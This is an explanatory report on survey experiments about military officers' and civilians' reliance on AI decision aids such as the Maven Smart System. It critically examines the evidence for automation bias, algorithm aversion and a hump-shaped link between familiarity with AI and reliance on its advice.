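# Survey experiments on military officers' trust in AI decision aids

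## What an AI decision aid is, and how trust in it is measured

An AI decision aid, which armed forces also call an AI decision-support system, is software that gives a person a recommendation or assessment to accept or reject. It might advise a military staff on whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, which of several hundred sites to strike first, or which route a supply convoy should take. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) class most military aids as still in research and development. Some are in service, though. Ukrainian forces use a system named Delta to query battlefield sensor data, and the Israeli military has taken targeting recommendations in Gaza from systems named Gospel and Lavender.

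A small group of researchers, many of them political scientists, has studied when officers accept AI advice and when they override it. They usually use survey experiments, which are questionnaires that randomly assign each respondent a wording or scenario. Officers are hard to recruit, and much of the evidence comes from other people. The best-known cross-national result, a hump-shaped link between familiarity with AI and reliance on its advice, comes from a survey of 9,000 members of the public in nine countries.

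### The Maven Smart System

The clearest example of a fielded aid is the US military's Maven Smart System. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon experiment in searching drone footage for objects that human analysts were struggling to find. The government owns the current system, and the data-analytics company Palantir develops it (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

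Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that staff can then list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. For a given target, the software also proposes which unit is best placed to strike, along what line of attack and with which munition. The commander selects by clicking on a screen. After the strike, the software processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

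The United States used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that it began on 28 February 2026. Terrill reports that Defense Department officials credit the system with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. The target counts are officials' own figures, and they are evidence of speed but not of whether the targets were the right ones.

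Software that does this much could in principle pass a target straight to a weapon, but US commanders say that a person always stands in between. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes this wording and reports the president's June 2026 order for an updated version. One practical reason to keep a person involved is that they may know something missing from the database, for instance that a building on an old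 military map is now a school. There is also a legal reason, because the laws of war place duties on people, who can answer for a decision as software cannot.

This arrangement may change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Joint Staff approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine describes a human initiating each action in current practice, but anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them.

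Even under the present rule, much depends on how the human reviewer uses the time available. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators in the Iran campaign had an "exceedingly small" window to check each package of intelligence. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, who worried that approval could become a formality.

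Such worries are hard to settle from the record, as the US strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab shows. The strike, on the first day of the war, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Cooper's command found that out-of-date maps still showed the site as military and that it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not the new technology. O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November. Even after a full inquiry, it would be hard to know what the reviewers would have decided without the software. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment by withholding or falsifying the software's advice and seeing what changes.

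### Stated trust and reliance

Researchers often use the word "trust" for two different measures. Stated trust is a respondent's rating of how reliably they expect a system to perform. Reliance is whether a person accepts the system's advice, rejects it, or changes an answer because of it.

*What is Human in Judgment* uses both measures. Kahn and colleagues measured reliance by the switching rate, the share of trials in which a respondent changed their first answer after seeing advice. They measured stated trust by asking respondents afterwards to agree or disagree with seven statements about AI. Some of these, such as that AI is more accurate than people, are close to the definition above. Others concern general attitudes, such as whether AI is exciting or sinister, and someone could find AI exciting but expect a particular target-recognition program to fail. A score on such a scale is therefore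 a loose measure of trust in any one aid.

An officer's stated trust in a system can also differ from her reliance on it for good reasons. She may overrule a system she rates highly because she will be blamed for a mistake, or accept advice from one she distrusts because she has thirty seconds and no other information.

### Relying too much, too little and about right

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mistake it produces. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, a radar operator who has stopped watching the screen misses an aircraft that the software failed to flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's wrong advice. Automation bias is older than AI. The brief cites the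 British Post Office, where managers trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial contrary evidence, and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though the evidence favours following it. The standard military example is the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

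Calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's accuracy. Suppose an aid labels aircraft as friendly or hostile and is right 80 times in 100. Three officers use it. Each would be right 60 times in 100 working alone, and their mistakes are independent of the aid's. Each officer's own judgment will then agree with the aid's on 56 of every 100 aircraft, correctly on 48 and wrongly on 8. On the other 44, the aid is right 32 times and the officer 12 times. The first officer always follows the aid, and the second never does. The third looks again whenever she and the aid disagree, and catches most of its errors.

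| Out of 100 aircraft | Always follows | Never follows | Follows selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that are right | 80 | 60 | 85 |
| First answers changed | 44 | 0 | 31 |
| Wrong advice followed against a right first answer | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 32 | 4 |

The selective officer does best and outperforms the aid alone. The second officer, who is averse to the aid, turns down right advice 32 times and ends up with 20 fewer correct answers than the officer who always agrees with it. The row of changed answers includes switching rates of 44 in 100 and 31 in 100, but a researcher cannot tell from these rates which officer is using the aid well without also knowing when the advice was right.

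Even then, a mistake does not prove bias. If the first officer cannot tell good advice from bad, his best policy is to follow the aid every time, since that gives him 80 right answers instead of 60. A researcher counting errors of commission would still find 12. Such errors point to automation bias only if the person had some way to check the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in their easier trials, where respondents could compare the visible shape of an aircraft with a printed guide. They acknowledge a similar weakness in counting rejected advice, since a respondent who keeps a first answer may distrust the algorithm or may feel sure of the answer.

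How much an officer should rely on the aid also depends on circumstances. If fog cuts the aid's accuracy to 50 in 100, an officer who always follows it gets only 50 right and would do better alone. A well-calibrated officer relies on it less that day, but only if she learns that its accuracy has fallen. In real operations, officers may not know how accurate the aid is. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Newsmax, and Shabibi (2026) reported in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

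A 2016 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, concluded that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is probably because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

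### How the experiments work

All of these studies depend on random assignment. Suppose 200 officers read a vignette, a short fictional scenario, in which an aid recommends a strike. A computer picks 100 of them at random to read that the aid has passed extensive testing, and the other 100 read that testing is still under way. Everyone then rates their trust in the aid from 1 to 5. If the first group averages 3.6 and the second 3.1, the estimated effect of the testing record is 0.5 points. Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same mix of ages, ranks and enthusiasm for technology, so the main difference between them is what they read about testing.

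That design compares different people with each other, whereas a within-subject design compares each person's own answers. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, respondents judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After each judgement, they saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or revise their answer. The researchers also randomised the source of the advice, how well tested the source was, and whether the advice was right, so the study combines both methods. Comparing the answers before and after the advice shows whether respondents changed them, and the random assignment indicates which features of the advice made a change more likely. Because the researchers observe an action, the design measures reliance, though only in a game with drawings of aeroplanes and no lives at stake.

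A conjoint experiment varies many features of a described option at once. A researcher might describe an aid by its error rate, its purpose and the degree of human control over it, and have a computer choose each feature at random for every description. Each officer rates several descriptions. To find the effect of human control, the researcher compares the average rating of descriptions in which a person approves every strike, say 3.8, with the average for those in which a person only monitors, say 3.2. Error rates and purposes vary at random in both sets, so their effects roughly cancel out, and the difference of 0.6 is the estimated effect of human control.

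The method suits senior officers, who are few, because each one gives several ratings and the researcher can study several features at once. But the officers rate a written description of an aid without using it, so the method measures stated trust and does not directly measure reliance.

### Who answers

The respondents fall into three groups. Members of the general public are the easiest to reach, and polling firms can supply thousands of them in many countries. Cadets are students at a military academy who become junior officers when they graduate. War-college officers are mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, studying at a school for the senior officers from whom generals and admirals are chosen.

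Researchers most want to survey officers, because they have the training and will bear the responsibility. But officers are scarce and busy, and researchers usually need a military school's help to reach them. Some researchers survey cadets as a compromise. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin defend their use of students at West Point, the US Army's academy, arguing that the army picks its leaders overwhelmingly from West Point graduates and that cadets receive both military training and instruction in AI. However, cadets have not yet run a headquarters or approved a strike, and the same researchers call for further tests on mid-career and late-career officers. In all three groups, respondents are often volunteers, who may differ from those who decline.

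Officers are not the only users of these systems. The Marine Corps licence that Terrill describes gives personnel "at any echelon" access to Maven, and about 5,500 marines used it in one month in the summer of 2026. Many of those who first see a recommendation and decide whether to pass it up the chain of command are probably enlisted analysts. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin list non-commissioned officers among the groups that researchers have yet to test.

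## How familiarity with AI changed reliance on its advice in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked about 9,000 adults to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They gave respondents advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and recorded who changed their answers. People moderately familiar with AI changed their answers most often. Horowitz and Kahn preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They ran the survey in 2022, three years before they and a colleague gave the same task to West Point cadets.

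### Who took part

The respondents were a representative sample of adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. In China and Russia, the survey reached only city residents. The average respondent was 46 years old, and 52% were women.

Horowitz and Kahn chose the countries partly for their investment in AI. Eight ranked in the top twenty of Stanford University's AI Index for 2021. Russia ranked lower, but its government had announced that it intended to lead in AI. The nine countries also include both democracies and autocracies and span several regions.

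The researchers recruited civilians instead of officers and gave two reasons. Earlier research had found little difference in quality between the decisions of experts and those of the general public, so they expected to learn something about elites from a public sample. They also wanted to compare countries without experts' prior training distorting the comparison. Whether civilians can stand in for officers is disputed, and even a very large civilian sample cannot settle the question.

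### One respondent's session

Respondents saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They started with five practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and after each one they learned whether they were right.

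She then does ten test rounds, five easier ones followed by five harder ones. She now has either ten or seven seconds to answer, and something obscures part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds it completely hides one of the three features, so she may be unable to work out the answer from the picture.

Once she has answered, the survey usually shows her a recommendation from a supposed team member. A computer has drawn three things about it at random:

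- The adviser is an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser has "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", or is still undergoing it.
- The recommendation is right or wrong.

These choices produce eight versions of the advice. In a ninth version, the control, the respondent reads that her team could not reach her, and her first answer stands. In the other eight, she is shown her first answer again and gives a final one. The researchers count a switch if the two answers differ.

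After the tenth round, participants answer questions about what they know about AI, what they have used, and whether they agree with seven statements such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting." Asking these questions last avoids priming participants before the task. However, ten rounds with an AI adviser could change their opinion of AI, so the trust score is not a clean measure of their attitude before the task. Their answers about programming experience are less likely to have shifted.

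### Advice that was right half the time

Four of the eight versions of the advice were correct, so the advice was right in about half of the rounds. Respondents had no way of knowing that the algorithm described as "extensively tested" made as many mistakes as the one described as still in training.

Respondents changed 23 answers in 100, while someone who always followed the advice would have changed about 50. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it would contradict a respondent's first answer in about half the rounds, however good she was at the task. If respondents seldom switched away from advice that agreed with them, they followed advice that disagreed with them a little under half the time.

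Many respondents had little reason to stick with their own answers. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin, and a person who is guessing loses nothing, on average, by taking advice. But a trained radar operator has her own judgement to weigh against the machine's advice.

### The AI background index

Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's familiarity with AI from 0 to 1 on the AI background index. The index has three parts, and the question wording appears in the later West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues.

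*Familiarity* means exposure to AI as a topic. Respondents ticked the statements that applied to them, which ranged from having heard about AI through friends or the news to having extensive experience in AI research.

*Experience* means direct use. Respondents reported whether they could program and whether they had used nine kinds of product, including translation websites, voice assistants, self-driving cars and search engines. They then said which of these products they thought used AI, and they scored higher if they had used an AI product and recognised it as one.

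*Knowledge* was tested with two multiple-choice questions. One asked what types of AI there are. The right answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and the wrong ones included invented categories such as "signal learning".

Only 25 people, 0.28% of the sample, got both quiz questions fully right, so the researchers gave knowledge a weight of one fifth and familiarity and experience two fifths each. A respondent who scores 0.25 on familiarity, 0.30 on experience and 0 on knowledge gets 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.22, about the sample average. Scores of 0.50 on familiarity, 0.45 on experience and 0.20 on knowledge would give 0.42.

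With these weights, self-reports make up four fifths of the index, so someone who answers generously about themselves will score higher than an equally well-informed person who is modest. The later study weighted the three parts equally and added a question about science and engineering degrees, so scores in the two papers are not directly comparable.

### The predicted hump

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance to rise and then fall as people's background in AI increased. People who know almost nothing about AI would be wary and reject its advice (algorithm aversion). Those with a little knowledge would be overconfident in it and follow its advice too readily (automation bias). People with a lot of knowledge and experience would strike a better balance. The researchers compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something tend to overrate their ability.

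To test the idea, the researchers modelled the chance of a switch in rounds where the adviser was an AI algorithm. The model included the index and its square, which allows the fitted line to bend. It adjusted for the difficulty of the round, practice score, age, gender, education, political ideology, attitudes to AI and how the algorithm's testing was described. It also let each country have its own overall level of switching. The researchers then repeated the analysis with each part of the index on its own. The table gives the predicted chance of switching.

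| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The values in all four rows rise and then fall. Familiarity, the least demanding measure, has the tallest hump, and the most familiar respondents still switch more often than the least familiar. The drop at the end of the knowledge row is based on only 25 respondents, those with a perfect quiz score. Each received AI advice in about 4.4 of their ten rounds, so the prediction for the top of that scale is based on at most about 110 decisions.

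The model fits one curve to all nine countries pooled together, with only its height varying by country, so the result does not establish that the hump appears in Japan or Sweden alone. Separate curves would be imprecise, since each country has about 1,000 respondents and perhaps 250 of them are in the top quarter of the index.

The models also leave out about a third of the rounds with AI advice, using 26,214 of 39,903. This is probably because they exclude respondents who did not answer the questions on political ideology or attitudes to AI, where "I don't know" was an option. People who know least about AI seem most likely to choose that answer, so the models may be missing a large share of the people whom the theory describes as averse.

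### Where the curve turns down

The data support the rise in reliance at lower familiarity better than the fall at higher familiarity. Readers tend to remember the fall, because it suggests that experience with AI corrects over-reliance.

The model calculates the odds of switching. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25, or one switch for every four refusals. For a respondent with index score *x*, the model multiplies these odds by *e* raised to the power 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*². The two coefficients come from the article's preprint and may differ slightly from those in the journal's table. The exponent reaches its maximum of 0.27 when *x* is 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or 0.42. This raises the odds to 0.33 and the chance of switching to 25%, which matches the published peak.

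| Index score | Where it falls in the sample | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest possible score | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median respondent | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three quarters of respondents score below this | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the fitted curve | 25% |
| 0.60 | Far above most respondents | 24% |
| 0.83 | Close to the highest score recorded | 20% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16% |

The 16% at the end of the curve is the model's prediction for a score of 1, but no respondent scored that high. The highest score is 0.86 in the summary statistics and 0.90 in the discussion of the results, and the model predicts about 19% for either. The sharp final drop is therefore an extrapolation beyond the scores observed in the survey.

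Among the people surveyed, predicted switching mostly rises with the familiarity score and then flattens. It climbs by about three percentage points between a score of 0 and the median, stays between 23% and 25% until a score of about 0.6, and does not fall back to the level of complete novices until 0.83. More than three quarters of the sample are on the rising side of the curve.

Horowitz and Kahn also plotted the unadjusted average switching rate at each level of the index, and this plot fits their theory better than the model does. The average peaks near the mean score of 0.22, declines, and levels out beyond about 0.31. A respondent who scores 0.30 is past the peak on this plot but has not yet reached it in the model.

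The plain averages and the model's curve can differ for several reasons. The averages mix countries, so if people in one country scored high on the familiarity index and seldom changed an answer about anything, they would pull down the right-hand side of the plot even if familiarity with AI made no difference to any of them. The model removes such differences between countries, but its squared term always produces a symmetrical arch in the exponent, which must fall as steeply as it rose. The data at the crowded low end of the scale therefore help determine the curve's shape at the high end, where there are few data, and the curve cannot level off even if people's reliance on the advice does.

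### Testing for a real hump

The usual evidence for a hump is a negative and statistically significant coefficient on the squared term. Horowitz and Kahn report a coefficient of −1.547, with a standard error of 0.653, which is significant at the 5% level. This shows that the relationship is not a straight line, but does not show that it turns down. If the true switching rate rose from 20% to 25% and then stayed there, a model with a squared term would probably still produce a negative coefficient and a peak within the data.

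The two-lines test, which the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed in 2018, is stricter. The analyst splits the index at a break point and estimates one straight-line slope below it and another above it. A hump requires the lower slope to be clearly positive and the upper slope to be clearly negative. If the upper slope could easily be zero, the data show a plateau. The test's procedure for choosing the break point moves it to give more observations to the side with weaker evidence.

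The test's most important estimate would be the slope above the break. If the break were near 0.42, fewer than a quarter of the respondents would lie above it, and it would be hard to distinguish a gentle decline from no decline. If it were near 0.22, where the plain averages peak, close to half of the sample would lie above it, and a decline would be much easier to detect. The preprint bases the hump on the squared term and the plots and reports no separate slopes. There is fairly good evidence that complete novices switch less than people with some familiarity with AI, but weaker evidence that the most experienced switch less than those in the middle.

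### Testing record, practice scores and trust

Of three other influences relevant to how an armed force might introduce an aid, the effect of described testing is the easiest to interpret because the survey assigned the descriptions at random. Respondents changed their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often when the survey described the algorithm as extensively tested, and 1.6 points more often when it described the human analyst that way. The human analyst persuaded more people than the algorithm when both were described as well tested, but the algorithm persuaded more when both were described as half-trained. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may assume even an unfinished algorithm is less prone to error than an unfinished analyst.

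These effects are small compared with the effect of difficulty. When the adviser was an algorithm, respondents switched about 3.5 points more often in the harder rounds. This is sensible, because advice is more useful when the picture does not settle the question.

Respondents who did worse in the practice rounds also switched their answers more often. Those who got none of the five rounds right went on to change more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, against 18% among those who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a stand-in for self-confidence, since respondents learned how well they had done. Respondents with perfect scores also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials, switching about 20% of the time for the tested algorithm and 16% for the untested one. The exception was the tested human analyst, for whom the switching rate was about 24%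 whatever the respondent's practice score. Practice scores were not randomly assigned, so a good score might reflect confidence, or it might mean that the respondent could see the right answer and did not need help.

Finally, Horowitz and Kahn examined general trust in AI, which they measured with the seven statements. Of the respondents, 73% agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 62% found it exciting, while 43% thought it dangerous and 36% found it sinister. Describing the algorithm as tested made little difference to respondents with below-median trust, but it made those above the median substantially more likely to switch. They infer that people need some trust in the technology before a good testing record can persuade them. If that holds for soldiers, publishing test results would do little to convince the most sceptical users.

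The regression results seem to conflict with this account. The coefficient for attitudes to AI is negative in all four models, between −0.20 and −0.35, though clearly distinguishable from zero in only one. Taken at face value, the coefficients suggest that a more favourable view of AI went with slightly less switching when the other variables were held constant. They match the researchers' interpretation only if higher values of the variable mean a less favourable view.

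### Switching and automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn describe the middle of their curve as the zone of automation bias. But the curve plots the switching rate, which counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

Someone whose first answers are right in 60 of 100 rounds, and who then changes 20 answers, has a switching rate of 20%. She finishes with 80 correct answers if she switched only when the advice was right, or 40 if she switched only when it was wrong.

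For the same reason, the two ends of the curve are hard to interpret on their own. A switching rate of 20% at a score of 0 counts as aversion, while a lower rate of 16% at the top of the scale counts as balance. Only information about how accurate the switches were could justify the different labels.

In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn report the share of changed answers that went from wrong to right. Among respondents who got two or fewer practice rounds correct, that share rose with AI background from around 50% to nearly 70%. This is the study's best evidence that experience improves how people use advice, as opposed to how much of it they take.

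How impressive a share of good switches is depends on how often the first answers were wrong. Because the advice was right half the time, someone who always followed it would have a share of good switches equal to the share of her first answers that were wrong. Someone who was wrong 70% of the time would reach a 70% share without any skill. It seems unlikely that people with more AI background were so much worse at spotting aircraft, and if they were at least as good as others, they were choosing more wisely. But the group with high background and low practice scores must be small, and the improvement was smaller among people who had done well in practice.

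Kahn and colleagues later used their stricter measure, which was whether respondents followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds. In their sample of cadets and university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, the AI background index did not predict this error (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). However, they entered the index without its square, and a straight line fitted to a symmetrical hump is flat, so the result does not refute the hump. Still, no published analysis by the team shows a hump in how often respondents followed wrong advice, which is what the theory is about. The aircraft task cannot detect errors of omission, because a respondent who received no advice had no opportunity to correct her answer.

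Some respondents were told that the algorithm had been extensively tested and trained. A respondent who believed this, had seven seconds and could not see the tail was right to expect the algorithm to do better than she would. She relied on the aid more than its 50% accuracy warranted, but that was reasonable given what she knew.

### Other explanations for the link with background

The researchers randomly assigned the adviser, its testing record and whether its advice was correct. They could not assign people's past experience with AI, so the hump-shaped link between familiarity and reliance comes from comparing different kinds of people and may have causes other than familiarity.

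One possible explanation is that some respondents say yes to most things. They would tick more boxes on the familiarity and experience lists, which raises their index score, and they might also accept a recommendation more readily. Together, these tendencies would make switching rise with the index at the low end even if knowledge of AI had no influence. Careless respondents would have a similar effect. Someone who hurries through and confirms every first answer never switches, and if she also skims the list of AI products, she will score near the bottom and her inattention will look like algorithm aversion.

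The survey's data could help to separate these explanations. Horowitz and Kahn fitted their curve to the rounds with AI advice, but they also had 40,255 rounds with advice from a human analyst. If the AI background index produced the same hump in those rounds, the pattern would reflect how people take advice in general. If the hump appeared only when the adviser was an algorithm, their explanation would have much stronger support. An experimenter could also train a random half of a group in how such systems fail, then compare the two halves on the aircraft task.

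The survey also dates from 2022. It asked about translation websites, voice assistants and customer-service chatbots, and many people who now use AI systems every day would score differently. Kahn and colleagues argue that the age of the data does little harm, because the aircraft task needs no technical knowledge and the average person is still in the early stages of learning about AI. Even if they are right, the location of the peak on a scale built in 2022 is a poor guide to where a population sits on that scale several years later.

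### Whether this is a Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is disputed. In the classic demonstration, researchers give people a test, ask them to estimate how well they did compared with others, and sort them by their actual scores. The lowest scorers overestimate themselves by a wide margin, and the highest scorers underestimate themselves a little. The traditional explanation is that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice this.

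Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if everyone had the same insight into their own ability. Suppose all the test-takers guess that they did better than 60% of the others, whatever their score. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by almost 50 percentile points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by almost 30. This produces the familiar chart although everyone in the example is equally self-aware. The question is whether the unskilled still show an extra lack of insight after allowing for this.

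Some evidence suggests that the Dunning–Kruger effect appears in ordinary testing but not when people work with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with AI assistance. They did better with its help but overestimated how well they had done. Using a computational model, the researchers found no Dunning–Kruger effect, although it was present in a comparable large sample from 2021 of people who worked without AI.

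This criticism does not apply to the hump itself. Horowitz and Kahn never asked respondents to rate their own understanding of AI or their confidence in an answer, so the hump cannot be a statistical artefact of comparing self-estimates with performance. For the same reason, it is not evidence for a Dunning–Kruger effect. The index adds a quiz score, which tests knowledge, to respondents' reports of their own exposure to AI, and this hides any difference between the two that would indicate overconfidence. The Dunning–Kruger effect is a hypothesis about why people in the middle of the scale switch more, and the survey does not test it.

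The LSAT experiment also gives a reason to doubt the last stage of the theory, in which the most experienced people are the best balanced. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. However, people who misjudge their own test scores may still be good at deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

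## The same test given to West Point cadets

In May 2025, three years after the survey of the public, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to cadets at West Point. They released the results as a preprint in April 2026 and revised it in May. When the algorithm gave wrong advice, the cadets followed it less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference. The difference appears reliable, but there is little evidence for that explanation. The researchers also found that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the algorithm, but this finding probably comes from how they counted.

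### The cadets and the civilians

All the cadets were taking SS307, West Point's introductory course in international relations. The course is compulsory, so enrollment did not depend on an interest in politics or computing. The course director emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 (44.6%) completed the survey. The median completion time was 12 minutes. Cadets who responded may differ from those who did not.

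For comparison, the researchers used the 702 respondents to the 2022 survey, from all nine countries, who said they had attended university and were 25 or younger. They call this group "demographically matched", but they only filtered by education and age rather than pairing each cadet with a similar civilian, and the groups still differed in many other ways.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
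| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Science or engineering education | 59% | 36% |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Score on the AI quiz questions (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Answers changed after advice | 14% | 23% |

The cadets knew much more about AI. Of the 236, 33 answered both quiz questions correctly, which almost nobody in the 2022 survey did. The practice scores matter even more for what follows, because the civilians scored barely above chance.

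### Three predictions

The researchers had two rival hypotheses about automation bias. Many scholars of military AI expect commanders to defer to software when they are under pressure to act faster than the enemy. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* describes this as the stress of battle making soldiers more willing to trust faulty output. If this view is right, cadets should show more automation bias than civilians (hypothesis 1). But West Point also teaches cadets to match their confidence in a system to its real accuracy, and it made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. If that teaching works, cadets should show less automation bias than civilians (hypothesis 2).

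Hypothesis 3 was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than civilians. The researchers expected this whichever of the first two hypotheses was right, because cadets who trusted software too much would be unlikely to reject its advice, and cadets with well-calibrated trust would use the software as intended.

The results contradicted hypothesis 1 and supported hypothesis 2. The researchers report that hypothesis 3 failed.

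### How often cadets followed wrong advice

To measure both kinds of error, the researchers sorted the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm into four groups. Following wrong advice counted as automation bias, and rejecting right advice counted as algorithm aversion. Rejecting wrong advice and following right advice counted as good decisions.

Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). A statistical model fitted to the rounds with wrong advice gave rates for the same mistake of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, about double the first figures.

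The discrepancy comes from the denominators. Four of the nine versions of the advice came from an algorithm, so the 236 cadets, who each did five easier rounds, should have received AI advice in about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds. The same calculation for the 702 civilians gives 1,560. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to these estimates, so they appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. About half of that advice should have been wrong.

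| Following wrong AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice (about 258 and 796) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The researchers' model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The model's sample size also fits. There should have been about 1,050 rounds with wrong advice, or about 920 after excluding people with no score for attitudes to AI, and the model used 870. The higher pair of figures is more useful because it gives the chance of following the algorithm when it is wrong.

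Even the higher pair of figures probably understates the gap. Respondents can switch to wrong advice only when their first answer is right, because a wrong first answer already matches the advice, and cadets probably gave more right first answers. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets followed wrong advice in about 10% of the rounds where it contradicted a right answer, and civilians in about 35%. The civilians may have improved by the test rounds. If their first answers were right 65% of the time, their figure would be about 28%.

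The cadets' result is based on only 20 mistakes, so the size of their gap with civilians is uncertain. In the model, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times a civilian's, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.81. The gap could be very large or fairly modest, but it is unlikely to be zero.

### Why the aversion figures are so similar

The researchers found algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that whatever makes cadets less likely to follow wrong advice does not make them more willing to follow right advice.

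But the counts behind these percentages are too high to include only rejections of advice. Cadets "rejected correct advice" in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds in which they received it. To reject advice, a respondent must first have given a different answer. If all 229 were rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 rounds, though they got 77% of the practice rounds right. For civilians, the figure would be 90%. The counts therefore almost certainly include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a correct first answer and the respondent kept it.

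Under this method of counting, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would show algorithm aversion in 50% of rounds, because the algorithm would confirm her answer in half of them and she would have no reason to change it. A cadet who was right 77% of the time at first and always followed the algorithm should score zero, but he would score 38.5%. The algorithm gives correct advice in half of the rounds, and in 77% of those it would match his first answer, so he would not switch.

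Cadets as a group could therefore score only between about 38.5%, if they accepted all correct advice, and 50%, if they rejected all of it. They scored 44.4%, about halfway between. Civilians, who were right 52% of the time in practice, could score between 26% and 50%, and they scored 45.1%, about four fifths of the way up. So when correct advice contradicted their first answer, cadets probably rejected it about half the time and civilians about 80% of the time.

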